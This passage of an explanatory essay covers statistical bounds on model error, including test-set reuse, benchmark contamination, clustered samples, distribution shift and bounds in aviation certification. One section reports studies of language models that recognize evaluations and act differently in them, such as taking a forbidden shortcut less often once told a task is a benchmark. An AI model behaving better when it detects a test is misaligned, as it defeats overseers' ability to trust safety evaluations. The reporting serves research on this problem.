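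- *Developers behave like the Ladder.* Blum and Hardt suggest that people mostly check whether a new model clearly beats the best one so far, and ignore the other information in the scores.
- *Models resemble each other.* Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet classifiers. Two of them were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Similar models give the developer fewer distinct chances to get lucky. On 50,000 images, the union bound lets her test about 257,000 models fixed in advance to within one point, and allowing for similarity raises this about fourfold.
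- *Many tasks have many categories.* A random guess among a thousand categories is almost always wrong, so its score reveals little about the right answers. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites theoretical results that reuse does less harm in such tasks.
- *Good models have short descriptions.* Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, estimate overfitting from the information needed to describe a model to an expert who has seen nothing published since the test set came out. If 100 bits are enough, the compression bound gives a margin of 2.7 points on 50,000 test images. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) offers a similar explanation for the behavior of AI research agents.

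Apart from the number of categories, these explanations depend on how people behave, which incentives can change. Kaggle's participants gained nothing by overfitting to the public scores, because they knew the private scores would decide the winner. A company that advertises its score on a public benchmark doesn't have that reason to avoid overfitting. A developer making a safety claim should therefore use a sealed test set once, or record the feedback she received and correct for it.

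### Test questions in the training data

*Contamination*, also called leakage, means that test items are in the training data. Language models train on huge amounts of internet text, and people post benchmark questions online, often with their answers. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) warns that contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith.

A model's error on a leaked question is training error, which a lookup table can reduce to zero. Suppose a model has a true error of 20% and has memorized the answers to 14% of a 10,000-question test. Its test error will be about 17.2%, and the Hoeffding upper bound will be 18.4%, which is below the true error. A larger test set makes this worse, because it narrows the margin without removing the bias. A union bound doesn't fix the problem either, since it would have to cover every model that training could have produced.

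In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) searched for copies of 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. They classified 13.8% of the questions as contaminated and estimated that contamination raised accuracy by 3 to 5.4 points, depending on the category. The contamination rate for philosophy was 66.7%, but rates for single subjects are very uncertain because the sample averages only nine questions per subject.

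They also hid an answer option or a word and asked six leading models to fill it in. By this test, 72.5% of the questions showed signs of memorization, over five times the rate from the text search. This figure probably overstates the problem, because a model can sometimes work out a missing option from the others.

Newly written questions provide a better baseline for such guesses. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applied the hidden-option test to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three guessed the hidden option much less often on newly generated problems than on existing benchmarks, which suggests real memorization. But they still guessed some options on the new, unpublished problems, perhaps because the options followed a pattern.

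Another approach is to change the tasks slightly and see whether the score falls. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) changed the requirements or the starting code of 89 programming tasks. The score of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and another model's score fell by 15.8 points. With so few tasks, each score has a standard error of up to about 5 points, and the changes may have made some tasks harder. The paper also reports more direct evidence of leakage. Models that had completed only the first stage of training reproduced whole benchmark questions, along with reference answers that weren't in the prompt.

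*Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes that the same overlap between training and test data can affect models differently, and that inflated scores don't necessarily change the ranking. Leakage invalidates an upper bound on one model's error more easily than it changes a ranking, because the bound fails even if every model's score rises equally.

The most reliable remedy is to use questions that didn't exist when training ended, or that nobody outside the testing organization has seen. *Uncheatable Eval* scores models on how well they predict newly published text, so there is no answer key to leak. Other benchmarks regularly add new questions. Searching the training data for copies of test questions is useful, but it misses paraphrases, so finding no copies doesn't restore the guarantee. Private questions can no longer be treated as unseen once a developer trains on records of earlier tests that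 used them.

### When 10,000 test items are worth 1,000

Unseen test examples can still be correlated. Suppose the developer tests the cat classifier on 10,000 frames, 100 from each of 100 videos. If the classifier gets all the frames of a video right or all of them wrong, the test gives her only as much information about its error rate as 100 independent examples would.

Real cases usually lie between this extreme and full independence. The standard correction divides the number of items by the *design effect*:

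effective sample size = m / ( 1 + (g − 1)ρ ),

where g is the average number of items in a group, or cluster, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. With ρ = 0 every item counts in full, and with ρ = 1 each cluster counts as one item.

Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is about 29% of the actual one. If AdvBench's 520 prompts were clustered like this, they would be equivalent to about 153 independent prompts, and a test with no failures would put the harm rate below about 2% instead of 0.57%. With no failures to compare, the developer couldn't estimate ρ from that test and would have to take it from other tests or assume a cautious value.

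When there are enough failures and successes, she can estimate the effect directly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the *clustered standard error* of an average score s̄:

SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/m²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) ).

SE is the usual standard error, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions i and j in the same cluster. If the model tends to get questions in a cluster right or wrong together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows.

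Miller computed both the clustered and the usual standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 and the usual one was 0.44, a ratio of 3.05. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so DROP's 9,622 questions have an effective sample size of 9,622/3.05², or about 1,030.

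| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ratio of standard errors | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems in several languages | 1.88 | about 710 |

RACE-H has barely a third as many questions as DROP but contains almost three times as much information about the average. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, is more extreme. It has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, and questions from the same rule have a correlation of about 0.9, so its effective sample size is about 130.

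The correction also depends on what the developer is measuring, so a benchmark has no single effective sample size. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared models ranked next to each other on MMLU-Pro, treating its 14 subjects as clusters. The median design effect was 1.88, but for one pair it was 31.5, because most of the difference between the two models came from particular subjects.

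These corrections are estimates and become unreliable when there are few clusters. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer and colleagues simulated small benchmarks, which are increasingly common because expert questions are expensive to write. Even with 100 independent questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. With clustered questions and small samples, Miller's correction also gave intervals that were too narrow.

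For independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval (a better approximation for proportions) or a Bayesian interval, which starts from a prior over possible accuracies. For clustered questions, they recommend a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate. Of the methods they tried, only this one produced intervals with the right coverage at every sample size.

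This is good advice for reporting scores, but it is less suited to safety certificates because the coverage is right only on average over many possible true accuracies. The simulation also drew these accuracies from the same prior that the Bayesian method assumed, although the method still generally did at least as well as the usual intervals when the prior was wrong. The exact binomial bound holds for independent items whatever the true error is.

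For clustered items, the developer can get a similar guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to any loss between 0 and 1. She treats the error rate on each video as a single result. If she drew the 100 videos independently and took 100 frames from each, the margin is 12.2 points, however correlated the frames within a video are. More frames from the same videos wouldn't reduce this margin, but using one frame from each of 10,000 independently drawn videos would reduce it to 1.2 points.

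## Do the guarantees hold when deployment data differ from test data?

A test set of 10,000 frames, each from a different independently drawn video, gives a valid upper bound on the error, but only for the kind of video the developer sampled. Every bound so far has this restriction, including the distribution-free ones.

A classifier that labels every phone picture correctly and every wildlife-camera picture wrongly would pass any test made of phone pictures, however large. The developer can't draw any conclusion about its accuracy on wildlife-camera pictures without an assumption or some data about the *distribution shift*, which is the difference between the test data and the data the classifier is used on.

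### Adding the distance between distributions

The simplest correction uses the *total variation distance*. For two distributions P and Q, this is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

Let P be the distribution of labeled test pictures and Q the distribution of labeled pictures in use. "The classifier gets this picture wrong" is one such event. Its probability under P is the true error on the test distribution, and its probability under Q is the true error in use. These can't differ by more than the largest difference for any event, so

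true error in use ≤ true error on the test distribution + TV(P, Q).

If the developer has certified an error of 1% and the distance is 0.1, the error in use could be as high as 11%. The actual error can come close to this limit. Suppose nine in ten of the customers' pictures resemble the test pictures, but the rest come from an infrared camera that the test set never covered. The distance is then 0.1. If the classifier gets every infrared picture wrong, its error in use is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or 10.9%.

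Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) point out in *A theory of learning from different domains* that nobody can accurately estimate the distance from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. For example, two samples of phone pictures will practically never have a picture in common, so they look completely different even if they come from the same distribution.

A developer can show that the distance is large by finding a rule that tells test pictures from customers' pictures. On an equal mix of the two, no rule can be right more than (1 + TV)/2 of the time, so a rule that is right 75% of the time on fresh pictures implies a distance of at least 0.5. If her rule does no better than chance, she can't conclude that the distance is small, because a better rule might exist.

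The distance can also be large when the shift is harmless. It reaches 1 when the two distributions don't overlap, as *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) notes. If every wildlife camera stamps the time in a corner of the picture and phones never do, the distance is 1 and the bound is vacuous, even if the classifier ignores the stamp.

Published versions of this bound differ in their constants and added terms. Ben-David and colleagues use twice the total variation distance and add a term for differences in labeling, so their formula would give at least 21% in the example above. Tian (2024, lecture slides) uses the total variation distance without doubling it and adds a VC term, which is needed when the error is measured on training data instead of a test set.

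### Reweighting the test set

If the developer knows exactly how the two distributions differ, she can often do better. *Importance weighting* multiplies the loss on each test picture by

w(x) = (probability of x in use) / (probability of x in the test distribution).

The average of these weighted losses is an unbiased estimate of the deployment error only if every input that can occur in deployment can also occur in the test distribution. As Mohri notes for this type of correction, it also assumes that the correct label for a given input is the same in both distributions.

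Suppose 4% of the developer's test pictures show cats at night, but 40% of her customers' pictures do. Night pictures then get a weight of 10 and all others get 0.625. Suppose also that 120 of the 500 mistakes on her test set were on the 400 night pictures and 380 were on the other 9,600. The weighted error is 14.4%, nearly three times the original 5%.

The weights also make Hoeffding's margin ten times as wide, or 12.2 percentage points, because a single mistake can now count for 10 instead of 1. In this example, she can avoid most of that increase by computing separate upper bounds on the error for night pictures and for the rest, each with a failure probability of δ/2, and then averaging the two bounds, weighted by each group's share of the pictures in deployment.

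| Method | Ceiling on the error in use |
|---|---|
| No correction | 6.2% (not valid) |
| Total variation distance of 0.36 | 42.2% |
| Importance weights | 26.6% |
| Separate ceilings for night and other pictures | 17.9% |

*(δ = 0.05)*

All three corrected ceilings assume that she knows the 40% figure and that her customers' night pictures otherwise resemble her own. For most shifts in the data, she would have to estimate a weight for every possible picture, and the formula doesn't account for errors in those estimates. Weighting can't help if the test set has no night pictures.

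### The worst distribution nearby

A developer who doesn't know the deployment distribution, but knows how far it can be from the test distribution, can instead bound the worst error over all distributions within that distance.

The usual choice is the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far the pictures have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike total variation, it stays small if every picture becomes slightly brighter. If the loss changes by at most L when a picture moves by one unit, and its label stays the same, then

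average loss in use ≤ average loss on the test distribution + L × distance.

The right-or-wrong loss jumps from 0 to 1, so no finite L limits how fast it changes, but the ramp loss from the Rademacher bounds has a finite L. For a linear classifier whose weight vector has norm 10 and whose margin is 1, L is 10. If the pictures have norm at most 1 and move by 0.01 on average, the shift raises the average ramp loss by at most 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

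For deep networks, a provable Lipschitz constant L usually comes from multiplying the layers' norms, which again makes it enormous. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* avoids the need for L by randomly transforming each input before the network classifies it. With enough noise, two slightly different pictures become nearly indistinguishable, so the network must treat them almost alike. The method works for any network, but its guarantee applies to the classifier with the added noise, which may be less accurate than the original.

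The developer still has to choose the radius. *Concave Certificates* (2026) derives a worst-case bound for deep networks that depends on this radius but not on the number of training examples, so collecting more pictures from the old distribution doesn't reduce the allowance for a new one. If the true shift exceeds the chosen radius, the guarantee doesn't apply.

### Measuring the shift with the hypothesis class

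Ben-David and colleagues define a distance between the two distributions that the developer can estimate from unlabeled pictures. They consider only events of the form "h and h′ disagree", where h and h′ are classifiers in the hypothesis class. The distance, called the *HΔH-divergence*, is twice the largest difference between the probabilities of such an event under the two distributions.

Let h* be the classifier in the class with the lowest combined error on the two distributions, and let λ be that combined error. For any classifier h in the class, the proof has three steps.

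1. In use, h can be wrong only if h* is wrong or the two disagree. So the error of h in use is at most the error of h* in use plus their rate of disagreement there.
2. By definition, this rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the test distribution by at most half the divergence.
3. On the test distribution, they can disagree only if one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their errors.

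Adding these up, and allowing for the fact that the developer estimates the divergence from u unlabeled pictures from each distribution, gives

true error in use ≤ true error on the test distribution + ½ (measured divergence) + 4√( (2d ln(2u) + ln(2/δ)) / u ) + λ,

with probability at least 1 − δ, where d is the VC dimension of the class. The test-set bound can limit the first term, which removes the complexity of the class from that part of the guarantee. But it returns in the square root. With d = 10 and 100,000 unlabeled pictures from each distribution, the square-root term alone is about 20 points. If d is 25 million, as in the cautious estimate for the image network, it falls below 100 points only with about 20 billion pictures from each.

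Large networks that can fit random labels can also learn to output "phone" for one sample and "wildlife camera" for the other, even if both samples came from phones. The measured divergence is then 2, its maximum, and the bound is vacuous. For simpler hypothesis classes, finding the best separating classifier is usually computationally intractable. An imperfect search underestimates the divergence, so the computed bound is no longer guaranteed to hold.

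Estimating the last term, λ, requires labels. Suppose 20% of the pictures in each distribution show tabbies, and the rangers who use the wildlife cameras count only wildcats as cats. Any classifier that labels tabbies correctly for phone users gets them wrong for the rangers, so λ is at least 20%. The pictures themselves would be the same if the rangers counted tabbies as cats, so unlabeled pictures can't show which definition the rangers use, no matter how many are collected.

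This theorem is more useful for explaining when learning transfers than for certifying a network's error. The developer doesn't need it if she can label pictures from the new distribution. With 1,000 independent labelled wildlife-camera pictures, the ordinary test-set bound has a margin of 3.9 points and requires no assumption about how phones and wildlife cameras differ.

### How large are the drops in practice?

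These formulas allow for the worst case, and actual shifts could be milder. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested a shift that should have been very small. They built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid workers the original labeling instructions.

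| Model | Original test error | Exact ceiling from the original test | Error on the new test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet, ImageNet | 17.1% | 17.4% | 27.8% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 21.7% | 22.0% | 33.0% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 43.5% | 43.9% | 56.0% |
| Best model, CIFAR-10 | 1.6% | 1.8% | 4.5% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 6.5% | 6.9% | 14.8% |

*(The ceilings are calculated from the original errors at 95% confidence.)*

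ResNet-152's error rose by more than 35 times the width of the test-set margin. The new ImageNet test set had 10,000 pictures, so random sampling could shift the measured error by only about one percentage point either way.

Recht and colleagues divide the remaining change into an *adaptivity gap*, caused by years of tuning models on the original test set, and a *distribution gap*. The ranking of models hardly changed, and each point of accuracy gained on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. Overfitting to the test set should instead have hurt the newest models most, because their developers had the most earlier scores to learn from. Recht and colleagues also recovered almost exactly the original accuracy by keeping only the easiest of their new images. They therefore attribute the drops mainly to slightly harder images. If they are right, the total variation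 distance between the two ImageNet distributions was at least about 0.1, despite a careful effort to make it zero.

Shifts in ordinary use can be larger. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten datasets with realistic shifts. A network that detects tumors in tissue slides was 93.2% accurate at the hospitals that supplied its training data and 70.3% accurate at a new one. A species classifier for wildlife cameras scored 47.0 out of 100 on cameras from its training data and 31.0 on new ones.

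A lower score at a new place could also mean that the task is harder there. Where possible, Koh and colleagues checked this by adding data from the new places to the training set. For detecting wheat heads in photographs, this raised accuracy in the new fields from 49.6% to 63.3%, so harder fields alone can't explain most of that difference. But they deliberately chose datasets with large drops and left out others where they found no appreciable drop, including one on driving scenes in different locations. WILDS therefore shows that large drops occur, but not how common they are.

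Larger training sets haven't removed the problem. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large image models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of ordinary edits, such as compression and brightness changes. They found that the models were generally not robust and that the edits also made classifiers built on them less accurate. *WildIng* (2026) reports that wildlife classifiers based on CLIP, a model trained on images and text, often perform poorly in new places.

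In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) trained language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on prompts from real chatbot conversations. The training prompts came from one period, group of users or place, and the test prompts came from another. They compared each model with the same base model trained on prompts that included the new period or came from the new group or place. The model with mismatched training data lost 73% of the comparisons on average, and 88% between user groups. These results show that a model's performance can depend heavily on whose prompts it was trained on. However, the percentages are not error rates, because another language model judged only which answer was better, and the losing answer may be perfectly acceptable.

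A guarantee can also fail when the data stay the same but the model changes. *Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible answers and uses held-out examples to make the set large enough to contain the right one at a chosen rate. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) calibrated such sets on models with one setting for numerical precision or randomness, then deployed them with another. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, the sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when the settings matched. With mismatched settings the average was 63.9%, and with the worst choices of settings it was 50.8%. On a dataset of phone commands, the average stayed within a few percentage points of the chosen rate. Because coverage can drop this much, a developer who compresses a model after testing it should test it again.

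### What an average can hide

A change in who uses a system matters most when the system works badly for some users. In one WILDS dataset, the task is to recognize toxic online comments, some of which mention demographic groups. Average accuracy was 92.2%, but accuracy in the worst group was 56.0%. In another, the task is to predict star ratings from product reviews. Average accuracy was 71.9%, but for a tenth of reviewers it was 53.8% or less.

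A bound on average error only weakly limits the error for each group. If a group makes up a share s of the data, its error can be as high as the bound divided by s. With a bound of 6.2%, a group that makes up 20% of the pictures could have an error as high as 31%.

To certify each of g groups, the developer assigns every group a failure probability of δ/g. She then needs ln(g/δ)/(2ε²) pictures per group for a margin of ε, by Hoeffding's formula.

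| Groups | Pictures per group, 1-point margin | Total, 1-point margin | Total, 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 600 |
| 10 | 26,500 | 265,000 | 10,600 |
| 100 | 38,000 | 3.8 million | 152,000 |
| 1,000 | 49,500 | 49.5 million | 2 million |

*(δ = 0.05, groups that don't overlap)*

The union bound adds few pictures to the total. Most of the increase comes from needing a separate test set for every group. The totals assume that she can collect pictures from each group directly. If she samples at random and the smallest of ten groups makes up 4% of the population, she needs about 660,000 pictures to get 26,500 from that group. Groups on which the network makes no errors need fewer pictures. If it makes none on about 760 pictures from each of 100 groups, the bound puts every group's error below 1%.

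In return, she gets protection against changes in the groups' proportions. If the error on every group is below 8%, so is the error on any mixture of them, as long as the pictures within each group still follow the same distribution as before.

Separate error bounds for each group don't cover a group that was missing from the test, such as a new hospital. If the developer can treat the tested hospitals as random draws from a larger population, she can bound the average error at new hospitals by counting each tested hospital's error rate as a single result. Even if all 323 cameras in the WILDS wildlife dataset were available for testing, the margin on the average error at new cameras would be 6.8 percentage points. The tumor dataset comes from only five hospitals, so its margin would be 55 points, however many slides each hospital provided.

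### An adversary who chooses the inputs

The corrections so far assume that deployment inputs follow some fixed distribution. An attacker can look for an input that makes the system fail and use it repeatedly. The error rate on the attacker's inputs is then 100%, whatever it was on the test distribution.

A low failure rate doesn't rule out a successful attack. A model that gives no harmful responses to AdvBench's 520 prompts could still have a harm rate of 0.5%. At that rate, someone who tries similar prompts at random should expect to succeed after about 200 attempts. An attacker who learns from each refusal may need fewer.

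If the attacker can only make limited changes to ordinary inputs, the developer can still use a test-set bound. She counts a test picture as a failure if at least one allowed change would make the classifier mislabel it. This worst-case loss is fixed for each picture, so the coin-flip argument applies as before. If 900 of her 10,000 pictures fail this stricter test, the error under attack is at most 10.2% with 95% confidence.

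For this to be valid, she has to prove that no allowed change to the other 9,100 pictures causes a mistake. If she only searches for harmful changes and finds none, an attacker might find one she missed. The attacker must also be unable to choose the starting picture, because otherwise they would pick one of those that fail.

Similar limits apply to bounds computed from training data. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives a guarantee for adversarial inputs and other corruptions, provided that they change the distribution by no more than a set amount. This condition is plausible for small changes to an image but fits language models poorly, because users can enter any text.

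### Models that recognize a test

A language model can create a similar problem without an outside attacker. If it can distinguish tests from ordinary use and behaves differently in each, the test results measure only its behavior in tests.

Recent models are fairly good at telling evaluations from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 746 records of conversations and coding sessions to 12 models and asked whether each record came from an evaluation or from real use. They scored each model by its *AUROC*, the probability that it rates a random evaluation record as more test-like than a random record of real use. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of the three companies with closed models scored highest in its family.

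These scores also limit how tight the total variation bound can be. If the distance is t, the AUROC is at most 1 − (1 − t)²/2, so a score of 0.89 implies a distance of at least 0.53 between the two sets of records, ignoring sampling error. If the failure rate on such tests is certified to be at most 1%, the bound on the failure rate in real use is therefore 54% or higher.

A model may recognize a test and still behave as usual, so what the bound permits may not happen. Li and colleagues measured whether models could recognize a test when asked, but not whether they act on that recognition unprompted. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), simple classifiers could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activations of each of the six models examined. But *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak connection between detecting a test and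 behaving differently, although it studied the behavior of just one model in depth.

The evidence on behavior is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models acting as agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed the results substantially. Naming a wrong purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from naming the right one.

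The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found the more worrying pattern in a recent Anthropic model. Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at a task. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls the results tentative. They don't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's, since the added line hints at what the benchmark measures.

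If the 7% had come from 10,000 independent attempts, the exact test-set ceiling would have been about 7.4%. That ceiling would have been correct for prompts with the extra line, but the rate for prompts without the line was over four times as high. Because the effect can raise or lower the rate, a developer can't correct for it by adding a fixed allowance.

Developers don't always report how much a model's behavior changes when it recognizes a test. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that in 43% of automated audit transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card gives little or no indication of how the model's behavior changed. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language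 Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

One remedy is to make tests harder to recognize. Researchers can take real conversations, remove the last reply and let the new model write its own. Li and colleagues found that these conversations still carry traces of the model that wrote the earlier replies, even after the last nine messages are replaced. Another method, which requires access to the model's internals, changes its activations so that it behaves in a test as it does with real users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which this worked on a model trained to behave differently in tests.

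A developer can also sample from actual use. If she draws 10,000 independent interactions at random from last month's traffic and grades them correctly, the usual margin of 1.2 points applies to that month, even if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. She can't do this before release, and any harm the sample reveals has already happened. Next month's users may differ, so she has to keep sampling or restrict the system to a defined set of conditions that she has tested. Engineers of self-driving cars call the conditions a system is designed for its operational design domain.

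## What have these bounds contributed to safety certification?

Aviation authorities also approve systems for a defined set of operating conditions, and they have considered requiring a generalization bound as evidence that a neural network will work throughout them. In 2019 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began to study the question with Daedalean, a Zurich company that develops software for autonomous flight. Their report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN, 2020), outlined what EASA calls learning assurance, the evidence that a developer gathers at each step of building a trained system. In a presentation of the project, EASA called a generalization guarantee "a crucial characteristic" of this approach.

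### From a grid of bounds to an objective

CoDANN classified generalization bounds by whether they depend on the data and whether they depend on the learning algorithm. A VC bound depends on neither, so a developer can compute it at the design stage, whereas bounds that depend on both usually require the trained network.

The distinction matters because EASA wants evidence both before and after training. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which the developer sets requirements, prepares data, trains candidate networks and evaluates a single trained model on the test set. The developer then transfers the model to the aircraft's hardware and checks that the transfer has preserved its performance. EASA's objective LM-04 calls for a quantified generalization guarantee, and LM-14 calls for a check of that guarantee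 against the test data.

Cima and colleagues also correct a misleading passage in the first report by stating that the test set is not used to train models or choose among them. They allow testing several models, but only under careful control, since the tests could otherwise invalidate the guarantee.

A research project called MLEAP then tried to meet these objectives. EASA commissioned it from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis, but its findings are not EASA's official position. In *MLEAP*, the executive summary of May 2024, Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues report that they added newer bounds to the CoDANN grid. They also warn that some norm-based measures correlate negatively with generalization, as Jiang and colleagues had found for the spectral-norm bound.

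### The sample-size rule

EASA's MLEAP report gives the two-sided test-set formula, m ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), as a rule for the size of the test set. For ε = 0.0001 (a hundredth of a percentage point) and δ = 0.01, the formula requires at least 265 million examples.

The required number of examples grows with the square of 1/ε and only with the logarithm of 1/δ, although the team describes it as growing exponentially with the tightness of the margin and the confidence. For a margin of one point at 90% confidence, the formula gives about 15,000 examples. A footnote puts the number at almost 50,000, which would give a confidence of about 99.99%.

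Both mistakes exaggerate the number of test examples needed, and the team cites that number as its reason for turning to other bounds. Those bounds generally need more examples for the same margin, because they add a complexity term. The figure of 265 million also comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is very loose for low error rates. If a network makes no mistakes on about 46,000 test examples, its true error is below 0.01% with 99% confidence.

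### Bounds for pictures of clothing

The MLEAP team first tried its bounds on Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of clothing in ten categories. The team trained three convolutional and three fully connected networks, with between 567,000 and 22 million parameters. It used cross-entropy loss, which is 2.3 for uniform guessing. The gap between training and test loss was at most 0.4, and the team wanted a bound of about that size.

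| What the bound is based on | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Norms of the layers | 136 to 62,218 | 1.8 to 147 |
| Separation between the categories | – | 2.2 to 2.8 |
| PAC-Bayes, Catoni's version | 21 to 829 | 9.8 to 67 |
| PAC-Bayes, McAllester's version | 4 to 28 | 1.2 to 4.9 |
| PAC-Bayes, a version with an explicit training-error term | 1,023 to 6,438 | 3 to 49 |
| Compression | 3 to 21 | 3 to 21 |
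| Stability when one training example changes | 11 | 11 |
| Stability of gradient descent | 1.8 | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| Variability of the decision boundary | 10 | 10 |

*(Limits on the gap for the six networks, which the team labels as 95% confidence)*

None of these values is small enough to be useful, and some reflect the team's assumptions more than the networks. *Algorithmic stability* is the most that the loss on any example can change when someone replaces one training example. If it is γ, a bound by Feldman and Vondrák (2018) limits the gap to

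8√( (2γ + 1/n) · ln(8/δ) ).

The team assumed γ = 0.2, which gives a bound of 11 for every network. With 60,000 examples and perfect stability (γ = 0), the same formula would give 0.07. To get a bound of 0.4, the developer would have to show that replacing one picture never changes the loss by more than about 0.00025.

The lowest values before training come from a theorem by Hardt and colleagues (2016) that requires a convex loss, meaning one shaped like a single bowl over the space of weights. Deep networks don't satisfy this condition. The theorem also bounds only an average over training runs, so it doesn't support the 95% label. McAllester's formula assumes a loss between 0 and 1, but cross-entropy can be larger. Its values are valid only if the team rescaled the loss, and then any value above 1 is vacuous.

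The bounds were also a poor guide to design. Before training, they were lowest for the smallest fully connected network, but a network with six times as many parameters did better in validation. The team then built a convolutional network with 424,810 parameters to lower the bounds. Catoni's bound, computed after training, fell from 14.4 to 0.8, but accuracy on the test pictures fell from 91% to 89%. The exact test-set ceiling on the error rate would have risen from about 9.5% to 11.5%, so the two bounds rank these networks in opposite orders.

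Another experiment enlarged the training set with rotated and shifted copies of the pictures. The test loss fell until the set reached 100,000 pictures, including 40,000 copies, and then rose. Copies of the same picture aren't independent, and rotated pictures don't follow the test distribution. A developer who counted every copy in the sample size n would have seen her bound improve even as the test loss rose.

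### Three aviation systems

EASA's MLEAP report also covers three aviation tasks, with models and data from Airbus projects and open sources.

When another aircraft is near, the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu tells a drone to turn left or right, gently or sharply, or to do nothing. The original system looks up its advice in a table with 600 million entries. Forty-five small networks replace the table to save memory. Each has six hidden layers and about 13,000 parameters, and was trained on more than 13 million examples.

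An object detector with about 7 million parameters looks for dents and lightning strikes in photographs of aircraft. The dataset for dents had 3,659 photographs.

*Speech transcription.* Networks with over 300 million parameters transcribe conversations between pilots and air traffic controllers. The Airbus dataset has 6,826 recordings.

| System | Layer norms | Catoni | McAllester | PAC-Bayes with training-error term |
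|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dents, before training | 219,999 | 2,250 | 28,372 | 1,609,964 |
| Dents, after training | 4,642 | 52 | 15 | 468 |
| Speech, before training | 810 | 40 million | 1 million | 3 billion |
| Speech, after training | 7 | 2,255 | 90 | 16,425 |
| Collision avoidance, before training | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Collision avoidance, after training | 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.06 | 0.008 |

The team concludes that relatively small networks can have tight bounds. About deep networks it writes "We cannot conclude", because their bounds are vacuous.

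The difference probably comes mainly from the number of training examples per parameter, not from depth. The collision-avoidance networks have more layers than the smallest clothing network, whose bounds were all above 1, but they have about a thousand training examples per parameter. The clothing network has about one example for every nine parameters. In the simple compression bound, storing 13,000 weights at 32 bits each gives a margin of about 10 percentage points with 13 million examples. This is close to McAllester's 0.11 before training, so the number of examples alone accounts for most of the tightness.

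Even the tight values are weak evidence of safety. The stated aim is to reproduce the table, which the developer can check directly by running the networks on all 600 million entries. The developer needs a bound only for situations between the entries, but the table isn't an i.i.d. sample of those, because it gives rare encounters as much space as common ones.

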